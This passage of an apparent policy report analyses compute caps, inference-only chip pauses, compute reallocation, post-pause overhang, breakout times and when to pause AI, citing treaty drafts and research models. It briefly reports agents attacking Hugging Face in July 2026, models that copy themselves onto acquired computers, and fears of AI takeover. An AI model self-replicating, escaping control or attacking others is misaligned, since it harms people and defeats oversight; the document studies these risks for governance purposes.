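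*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, gives a somewhat more hopeful assessment. Diverting chips gets easier when a violation needs fewer of them, but the review finds no cluster size at which tracking stops working altogether. It suggests tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips when the limits become very low.

Politics could delay cuts to the limits. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body can lower a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either could refuse because a cut would hurt its own industry. Lowering the limit on a schedule fixed in advance might avoid some of these disputes, but nobody can know how fast methods will improve. MIRI's draft allows medium-sized training runs, so inspectors could watch how capable those models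 become and adjust the limits accordingly.

### Higher limits

Other proposals would allow more training compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. He wants to keep AI as a set of tools and prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Laws would set the limits, and security features in the chips, similar to those in modern phones, would help enforce them.

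In early 2025, 10²⁷ FLOP was far above most training runs. It still is, but the same compute now produces a more capable model. If training efficiency has tripled each year since March 2025, a limit equivalent to Aguirre's original one would be about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026. If it has grown sixfold each year, the limit would be about 4 × 10²⁵. Many of the 2026 Claude models could be well below even these adjusted limits. A cap at 10²⁷ would have let Anthropic train nearly every model it released that year, even with ten times the compute.

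Aguirre's limit on running speed would restrict the use of trained models as AI researchers, which most caps leave unrestricted. But the limit is high. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, it equals 100,000 human brains at the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. It is also enough to run about 30 million copies of a model that uses 10¹² parameters per token, with each copy generating 100 tokens a minute. If models become able to do AI research by themselves, a limit that high might not restrain them much.

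*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several treaty proposals that would let a joint international laboratory train models that nobody else may. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for this laboratory. Bilge would reserve those above 10²³ FLOP and ban any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety measures exist. That limit is just above GPT-4's training compute.

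The next table applies the formula to one legal run at each ceiling, again with assumed danger levels:

| Ceiling on a training run | Danger level 10²⁷, 3x a year | Danger level 10²⁷, 6x a year | Danger level 10²⁸, 3x a year | Danger level 10²⁸, 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft) | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Bilge) | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |
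| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) | 0 | 0 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

A high cap can still be useful if the dangerous level of training compute turns out to be several orders of magnitude above today's, and it disrupts the industry much less than a low one. It also needs fewer inspections, because only large data centres could break it. But it leaves little time to discover that the dangerous level was closer than people thought.

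### A pause built into the chips

An October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" is meant to avoid the problem by changing the hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. More than two dozen researchers published a working paper on the idea, and two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday adds that manufacturers could build the chips to run only approved models.

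The economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion piece that Mint published in English, that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Governments would phase out older chips that can also train models as inference-only chips became available. One possible design builds a particular model's parameters into the chip. Such chips are unattractive while companies keep replacing their models, but a pause would make them a better investment.

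Eichengreen and colleagues base their case on how large a violation would have to be. They accept that inspectors might never find somebody training a small model on one computer. But to go well beyond GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend to be using them for something else. Fithian estimates that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

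We can check that number against the claim that a cap would hold for a decade. If the chips were H100s at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five months. If a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute, a violator would need a million chips for five months. If inspectors can find any hidden group of more than 1,000 chips, that is 1,000 times as many as they could miss. With threefold progress a year, this margin lasts 6.3 years. For it to last ten years, progress would have to slow to twofold a year.

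Anthropic trained some frontier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which about 20,000 H100s can perform in five months. If a model trained with that much compute could be dangerous, 1,000 hidden H100s would fall short by a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), over the same period. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would close that gap in 2.7 years. For the cap to hold for a decade, efficiency could grow by no more than about 1.35 times a year.

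Progress could be that slow under a hardwired pause. Researchers would gradually lose the chips they use to test new training methods. The formula that Whitfill and colleagues fitted for OpenAI puts progress at about 1.35 times a year when research compute stops growing but staff numbers keep rising, and a shrinking stock of chips might slow research further. So the decade is plausible if governments retire the old chips, but much less so if they leave large research clusters running. Eichengreen and colleagues would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" with training-capable chips, and improvements found there could shorten the pause if others learned of them.

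Until enough inference-only chips exist, governments also have to find existing AI chips and verify that nobody is training on them. Fithian argues that expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail, because businesses claim it against tax, and that the whole of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Eichengreen and colleagues still list an incomplete census of chips among the main ways the pause could fail. They also assume that the United States and China both want to pause and lack only proof that the other is pausing.

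### Slowing research and chip production

Anything that slows algorithmic progress makes the whole margin last longer. If freezing research compute slowed progress to 0.13 OOMs a year, the 3.7 OOMs in the first example would last 28 years instead of 7.8. The estimate comes from data on one company, so the exact number means little, but it shows why restricting research could make the cap hold longer than another cut in the training limit would.

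Restrictions on algorithmic research would be hard to enforce. It helps that few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. However, about half of the pretraining innovations that Barnett examined would have been possible on eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would leave up to twice that many chips unmonitored.

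Software could look for restricted research on the chips that inspectors monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers classifiers that read everything a model receives and produces. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all clusters able to run one. The classifiers could not stop people in a secret data centre from improving algorithms and then training with them.

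A few researchers working in secret may matter more than average rates of progress suggest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would take 0.86 OOMs off the margin, equal to 1.8 years of progress at threefold a year, and might come without warning. A different approach to AI that needed little compute could make the cap useless. MIRI's draft would allow governments to extend the restrictions to such research, but they would first have to recognise it.

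Limits on chip production reduce the number of chips that could go missing and the computing power of a country that leaves the agreement. MIRI's draft would let the coalition's council limit yearly production for this reason. Such limits don't change how long a cap on one small cluster would hold. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that even a complete halt in production is feasible, because only a handful of companies control essential steps. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

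Governments could go further and dismantle existing chips and factories. Scher and colleagues think a country might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to train superintelligence. They decided against dismantling because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

### Better chips and many small sites

Better hardware can shrink the margin, as better methods do. If the rules limit the number of chips or their cost, and each year's chips do 1.5 times as much work as the last year's, the margin shrinks by an extra 0.18 OOMs a year. With threefold algorithmic progress each year, the 3.7-OOM margin would then last 5.7 years instead of 7.8. MIRI's draft avoids this by measuring clusters in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one. More efficient chips would still be easier to hide because they need less electricity for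 the same work, which is why the draft restricts research on chip design.

Training spread over many sites is a bigger problem for the cap. If developers could combine ten clusters without losing efficiency, they would have ten times the compute, and the cap would lose 1 OOM of margin, or 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year. With a hundred clusters, the loss would be 4.2 years. The real loss should be smaller because slow connections between sites waste part of that compute today, but research on decentralised training could reduce the waste. MIRI's draft restricts that research and defines a cluster partly by its memory and network connections.

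Barnett lists distributed training among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He adds a more speculative one, a new way of making AI chips without today's enormous factories. That would undermine production limits, MIRI's draft and the hardwired pause, which all depend on watching a small number of companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody can make frontier AI chips in secret today because the factories are too large and complex.

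### How long governments would keep to it

A cap can also end because one country no longer trusts the others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. At the start, 81% of its progress comes from that learning. If the leader stops, there is less and less to learn as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

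That year is also how long the leader has to notice a secret advance and respond. In Gan's main example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months. A follower that begins to cheat two years into the pause would catch up in only 5.7 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months of the pause, the time to respond drops below 6.9 months, and the monitoring then costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

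Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

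Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumed costs and benefits to each country. They are still sobering compared with the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that he uses as a test case. In his model, time runs out because compute grows, so limits on chip production would give countries more time. This is a stronger argument for such limits than their effect on the technical life of a cap.

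Unless nearly every capable country takes part, a rival outside the agreement could end the pause before the cap would otherwise fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In theory, most of the low caps above would last longer than that at threefold or sixfold progress.

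## What builds up during a pause and what happens when it ends

If a pause ends for political reasons before the cap itself fails, developers restart with chips and methods they didn't have when they stopped. This overhang lets them advance quickly, and its size depends mostly on which inputs the pause didn't restrict.

### Chips, algorithms and abilities

Chips accumulate during a pause if companies keep buying them while the rules forbid large training runs. The companies use these chips to serve customers or run small experiments, and when the rules end, they can use them for one large training run instead.

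Better algorithms accumulate when researchers find them but can't apply them at full scale. Inspectors can't count algorithms the way they count chips, and Larsen and colleagues point out that somebody could leak or steal them.

Abilities build up when a developer trains a model and doesn't release it, as with the three Anthropic models whose scores METR saw in 2026. A mandatory wait before release adds to the buildup, because training continues, and gives followers less to learn from. ChinaTalk supposes that Chinese companies gain about six months by following American ones. If American companies then held each model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the two groups' relative positions might barely change.

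| Policy | Chips | Algorithms | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of one training run | Yes | Mainly those that need large runs | No |
| Halt on any model better than today's, with research allowed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Yes, unless post-training uses them | Yes | No |
| Cap on the share of compute that goes to research | Yes, while they serve customers | Fewer, because research slows | No |
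| Delay before release | No | No | Yes |
| Halt in chip production only | No | No, because developers can use them | No |

Some progress can build up even during a strict pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considers making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would rule out frontier training. Companies could still generate training data beforehand for later use, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. According to AI Impacts, policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't have this problem.

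### How much two years would store

Suppose that governments cap the size of training runs for two years but leave chip purchases and research alone. Suppose also that the compute of the largest run would otherwise have grown 5 times a year, and that methods improve threefold a year. The store is then

log₁₀ (5²) + log₁₀ (3²) ≈ 1.4 + 0.95 ≈ 2.4 OOMs

The first big training run after the pause could have about 225 times the effective compute of the last one before it. If the rules also stop research on algorithms, the increase comes only from chips and is about 25 times (1.4 OOMs).

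The jump in capability when a pause ends may be smaller than 2.4 OOMs. Under a cap on run size, developers can still use most new methods in legal runs, so the best legal model might already have gained 0.95 OOMs by then. Lifting the cap would add the other 1.4. If the pause instead stopped all models better than those that existed when it began, the whole 2.4 OOMs would come when it ended.

The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2 times a year, and a company's largest training run can't grow faster than its stock forever. Methods might also improve more slowly under a cap. The formula Whitfill and colleagues fitted for OpenAI gives an improvement of about 2.1 times a year when only the size of the largest run stops growing. But if AI assistance makes software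 progress 2.4 times as fast, as METR's findings at Anthropic might imply, a threefold yearly improvement becomes about fourteenfold.

| Growth during the two years | From chips | From algorithms | Total store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 5x a year, methods 3x | 1.4 OOMs | 0.95 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| Chips 5x, no research on methods | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Chips 2.2x, methods 3x | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| Chips 5x, methods 2.1x | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
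| Chips 5x, methods 14x | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| No growth in chips, methods 3x | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the danger level is 1 or 2 OOMs away when a pause begins, the 2.4 OOMs stored up during it are enough for the first training run afterwards to pass that level, and nobody would have studied the models in between. If the gap is 6 OOMs, 3.6 would remain after that run, or about three more years of growth at the pre-pause rates. The central estimates for transformative AI that have held up best are 3 to 5 OOMs, and the stored compute would cover about half to four fifths of that.

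Companies might need a while to use what builds up during a pause. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and finishing the product. A 25-fold increase would add about 1.4 years, unless companies had built the clusters and planned the run during the pause.

### Whether growth catches up

In his AI Impacts essay, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, a company returns to the curve it would have followed without the pause. In the second, it continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thinks the truth is between the two but doesn't know where.

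The table compares the two models for a two-year halt, assuming effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3, or 1.18 OOMs). It leaves out the months the final training run takes.

| Remaining gap | Danger level without a halt | With a halt and full catch-up | With a halt and no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
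| 4 OOMs | 3.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 6 OOMs | 5.1 years | 5.1 years | 7.1 years |

With full catch-up, a halt delays the danger level only if developers would otherwise have reached it before the halt ended.

Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If methods improved threefold a year, the 2018 model would have been about as good as a 2023 model trained with 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than half a percent of GPT-4's training compute. Stockpiled chips are therefore much less useful if research on methods has stopped as well. Developers also learn from each run. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better for a company that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he can't say how much better.

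He also lists feedback loops that a pause would weaken. Better models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, and they help with the research. Weakening these loops would make full catch-up less likely.

How much compute builds up during a pause depends most on investment in chips. Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, argues that people who expect an overhang usually assume that hardware improves as fast during a pause as it would have without one. But AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, so restricting AI should reduce investment in better chips. If a pause cut growth in usable compute from 5 times a year to 2, usable compute would grow by only 0.6 OOMs in two years. This argument is strongest for a general ban on AI development. Under a cap that lets companies keep selling access to existing models, demand for chips could stay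 high.

The store also does less damage if governments release it slowly, and Stein-Perlman suggests raising the cap gradually. Adding 2.4 OOMs to ordinary growth over two years would double the usual pace, which is fast but would still let people study the intermediate models. This gradual release may not happen if the cap ends suddenly.

### Overhang in other technologies

Heninger looked for precedents in 21 case studies of possible jumps in technological progress and in a database of 135 entries, most of which track cost and production over time. He checked several hundred graphs for a clear trend followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the growth afterwards had to come from a better input, comparable to chips for AI. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

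The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress after that until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose very quickly for two years, without quite reaching the old trend, and stalled again. Record-breaking cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the pause in racing did not slow the engines' development.

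Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but those pauses had technical causes. Progress on the cables, for example, stalled because the next generation needed three changes at once. Heninger couldn't find usable cost data for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

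He gives several reasons why overhang might be rare. Temporary bans often become permanent, and governments seldom lift them completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the next year. A ban also drives away investors and students, and the talent is slow to return. He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, though he still considers overhang plausible.

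A commenter proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The powers built few battleships under the treaties, but aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, the American fleet then grew from seven large aircraft carriers and one small one to the equivalent of about 61 large ones by 1945, with each small carrier treated as 30% of a large one.

Heninger looked at data on total naval tonnage, which seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The blogger added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. Heninger didn't think the case changed his conclusion much, since tonnage mostly reflects how much a country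 wants to spend on its navy.

The war is a problem for the comparison, but it may also make the case relevant, because a pause in AI could end in an emergency too. Heninger's several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Hardly any of those technologies went through a pause imposed from outside and then completely lifted, so his search mostly shows that such pauses are rare.

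AI may have its own example. If gw is right that OpenAI had two years of unused pretraining research when it resumed scaling in early 2026, its loss fell seven times as fast partly because it was drawing on that overhang. But OpenAI kept its investors and staff in the meantime, whereas a legal ban might drive them away.

### Moving compute away from research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. This share would include experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, training, any AI systems that help with these, and work that improves both safety and capabilities. Companies would log every job on their chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

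In their example, the shift cuts capabilities research from 64% of the company's compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Auditing would be difficult because a company could disguise research as something else. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in the fuller version on the proposal's website that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains the mechanism with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI progress. The model measures capability by effective compute, which builds up as a company trains:

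yearly growth = training FLOP per year × efficiency ÷ effective compute so far

If the company loses nine tenths of its research compute, it keeps its best model, so capability doesn't fall. But effective compute immediately starts growing only a tenth as fast. Its growth rate then partly recovers as methods improve, until it matches the growth rate of efficiency, which is lower than before because researchers have less compute for experiments.

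Earlier models multiplied all past training compute by today's efficiency, even though new methods can't improve training that is already finished. They therefore underestimated the effect of a cut, but treating the cut as a loss of past training compute would overestimate that effect.

In the long run, the slowdown from a tenfold cut works out to

slowdown = 10^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research depends on compute, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, chosen for illustration, progress is 5.6 times slower. If ideas never get harder to find (b = 0), it is 3.2 times slower. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10, because a company with fewer chips needs better methods to reach the same capability, and those methods are hard to find. The median slowdown in the simulation is a factor of about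 6, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut. With 4.3 in place of 10 and the same a and b, progress is about 3 times slower than at full speed. If this delays the crossing by one year, the crossing takes about eighteen months instead of six. This is only a rough reconstruction, but it shows that the delay depends on how long the crossing would have taken at full speed.

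When the cap ends, companies could move chips back to research almost immediately, since the chips are already running. Raising research's share of compute from 15% back to 64% would give it 4.3 times the compute, an increase of 0.6 OOMs. If the company's total compute had also grown 2.2-fold during the year, research would have more than nine times as much as under the cap. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's draft agreement or the AI Futures Project's own Plan A.

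Taking compute from customers instead of from research would avoid this kind of overhang. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In this model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the move lowers it to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research comes within one percentage point of 51%. The result depends on safety research being as productive as he assumes, which nobody has shown for systems near the danger level.

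### Unused algorithms under a limit on loss

Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would create an overhang made up mostly of algorithms. Larsen and colleagues argue that companies would still have a reason to look for better pretraining methods, even though they couldn't use them to push the loss below the limit. If the limit were relaxed or a company broke it, progress could catch up very quickly, perhaps to near the original trend. The overhang would be somewhat smaller than under a limit on capability in general, because companies could keep improving their models after pretraining.

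Larsen and colleagues don't see this as a reason to reject the limit. They argue that an overhang is a net harm only if the faster progress later does more harm than the time gained now does good. Some overhangs never cause a jump, because the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually.

With a gap of 2 OOMs and no halt, developers reach the danger level in about 20 months, and safety researchers have improving models to study in the meantime. With the two-year halt in the table above and full catch-up, the researchers have 24 months with today's models, followed by a single training run of perhaps four months. They gain eight months overall but trade 16 months with improving models for 24 months with today's. The halt does net harm only if a month with improving models is worth more than a month and a half with today's.

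It could be worth that much. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable close to very dangerous models, because researchers then have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of the problem. But full catch-up is the worst case for a halt. If growth resumes at the old rate from the old level, researchers gain the extra 24 months and lose nothing.

### Breakout time

An overhang also matters while the pause is still in force, because it shortens breakout time, which is how long an actor that leaves would need to reach the danger level. Once the actor has prepared, most of that time is training:

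training time = FLOP still needed ÷ FLOP per day on the actor's chips

This example starts with a cluster that performs 10²⁶ FLOP in 95 days, and the gap is measured from a run of that size. The next table shows how long training would take on the actor's chips, with the methods available when it leaves. Growth rates are again 5 times a year for chips and 3 times a year for methods.

| Gap when the pause begins | Leaving at once | Leaving after two years, chips frozen | Leaving after two years, chips still growing |
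|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2.6 years | 3.5 months | 4 days |
| 2 OOMs | 26 years | 2.9 years | 6 weeks |
| 3 OOMs | 260 years | 29 years | 14 months |

Real attempts would take longer than the shortest times here, because developers have to prepare data, fix failed runs and train the model further afterwards. Developers would also shorten the longest times by buying chips or improving their methods instead of waiting decades. Even so, each OOM removed from the gap cuts training time by a factor of ten.

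When breakout takes years, the other parties have time to notice and respond. When it takes weeks, a party that suspects a rival of leaving may leave first, even if it would rather keep the pause. The expected value of a lead matters too. *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) argues that an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs is most plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last. If a lead would bring a lasting, decisive advantage, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring that gives others warning.

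Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this to the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030 while the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster), or about a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Companies would also publish new algorithms that the agreement forbids them to use, and anyone who left the agreement could apply them at once.

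Plan A tries to deter this by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would detect cheating within days and then carry out the destruction, which would also have to cover chip factories and much of the automated economy. The overhang matters less if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, because making it faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could make one possible.

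Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software advance slowly, though it isn't sure this is the safer approach. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that people had come to depend on. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and more compute would let developers use large models with readable reasoning instead of smaller ones whose reasoning is hidden.

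A country with a large lead in chips may be less afraid of a rival's breakout. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore slow down, then speed up again if China began to catch up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Both estimates weaken the case for the United States to leave a pause first. China would have more to fear, because American companies could quickly return their chips to research.

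## Whether to pause early, close to the danger level, or not at all

Governments would have to choose when to start a pause without knowing how far away the danger level is. If they pause too early, they give up benefits and may use up political patience on models that pose little danger. If they wait too long, the pause may fail within months, or somebody may already have built a dangerous system.

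### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose that the compute of the largest training run grows 5 times a year and that methods improve threefold. One more year at full speed then uses up

log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.70 + 0.48 ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs)

of the remaining gap. Under a cap at the size of the largest run so far, only methods keep improving, so the same 1.2 OOMs would last 1.2 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 2.5 years. A government that waits a year before imposing the cap therefore swaps 2.5 years for one, and developers reach the danger level about 1.5 years sooner.

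The table shows how many years from today developers would take to reach the danger level:

| Gap today | Cap now | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2.1 | Too late | Too late | 0.9 |
| 3 OOMs | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 OOMs | 12.6 | 11.1 | 9.6 | 5.1 |

The loss depends on how much of the progress comes from bigger runs, because a cap stops that part. If the largest run grows only 2.2 times a year, as OpenAI's stock of compute has, waiting a year loses about 0.7 years. If AI assistance makes methods improve fourteenfold a year, the loss is about 0.6 years, since even an early cap then achieves little. If methods improve threefold a year now but only 2.1-fold under a cap, the loss rises to about 2.6 years.

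Safety researchers can still have strong models under an early cap, because the models it allows keep getting better as methods improve. If the gap to superintelligence is 3 OOMs, a cap now and a cap in a year both leave 3.8 years for the last 1.8 OOMs, but the early cap also adds 1.5 years before that stretch begins.

So the case for waiting has to rest on the drawbacks of the cap itself. A cap delays the benefits of better AI, and voters or governments may tolerate it only for a limited time. If they will accept only two years, a cap that starts now uses up those two years while models are still at today's level. Most people who argue for a late pause assume something like this fixed limit, often without saying so.

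### The chance of going too far

Now suppose the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6 OOMs. Scaling up training compute by one OOM then has a one-in-six chance of passing the danger level. A year at the growth rates above adds 1.2 OOMs, which raises the chance to about one in five.

Getting through the first OOM safely would make the next one riskier, because the same probability would be spread over 5 OOMs instead of 6. The next step would carry a one-in-five chance, and the one after that a one-in-four chance.

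The even spread is only an assumption. Someone who puts 5% of the probability on the first OOM would accept a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the danger level by scaling up that far. The danger level may be well below transformative AI, so the central estimates for transformative AI that have held up best, at 3 to 5 OOMs, may not justify a figure that low. I don't know of any evidence that rules out a gap of less than 1 OOM between today's AI and the danger level.

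### Steps that nobody can take back

Pausing too late is worse than pausing unnecessarily if people can restart AI development after a pause but can't undo the creation of a dangerous system. Barnett makes this argument in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and grades them by how hard they would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of governments to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips.

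He rates the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are discoveries, a more efficient training method and a new approach that needs far less compute, and nobody can make researchers forget them. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing a model that can survive on its own by acquiring computers and copying itself to them.

Nobody could prove that every copy of the dangerous model was gone. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies, since developers spread a model across many chips and save it repeatedly. Even with tamper-proof logs of the whole run, somebody might recover the parameters from signals the hardware leaks, which would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

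The problem is worse if the model can spread by itself. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

Nobody can tell when any of these thresholds is close, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a future model will be able to do, or how to test whether a model could start dangerous AI development on its own. Barnett concludes that governments should act before the signals are clear.

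He wants governments to start with fairly modest steps, which he says explicitly are not a halt. They would track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, and exchange information with rivals. Fist and Khan take a similar position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They warn against deciding lightly to slow AI but support cheap preparations in case the risks of automated research prove serious.

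I find Barnett's argument a very strong case for preparing early. It is a weaker guide to when a cap should start, because the lack of visible thresholds would have been just as good a reason to stop in 2020. Governments still need some estimate of the compute gap to choose a date.

### The case for stopping late

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sorts the proposals from the debate that followed. A simple pause stops development for a while. A surgical pause is meant to come at the best moment, and a regulatory pause comes with a plan for what governments will do with the time.

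The main objection to the simple pause was that the companies most worried about safety would be the most likely to obey it. The pause's main benefit would be more time for alignment research, but researchers would make less progress in that time without advanced models to experiment on. Others in the debate wanted a conditional pause, which would begin only when tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities.

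In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense and questions what researchers would have done with the extra time. He argues that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are completely different and that researchers can learn an enormous amount from them. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even one or two years before critical capabilities arrive.

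Much of the technical research probably does depend on strong models. Nobody could have used GPT-4 to study how a swarm of agents coordinates an attack, as OpenAI's agents did against the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But chip tracking and inspection don't depend on strong models, and both might be much further along if governments had started work on them in 2023.

Waiting can also bring political support. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack and the speed-up in AI progress since the summer changed his mind about slowing down. According to Fist and Khan, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking their government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

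Governments have been less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that President Trump rejected Amodei's call and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Barnett argues that support might even shrink, because people and businesses will depend more on AI, investors will have more money at stake, and AI companies will have more to spend on lobbying.

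### Bostrom's calculation

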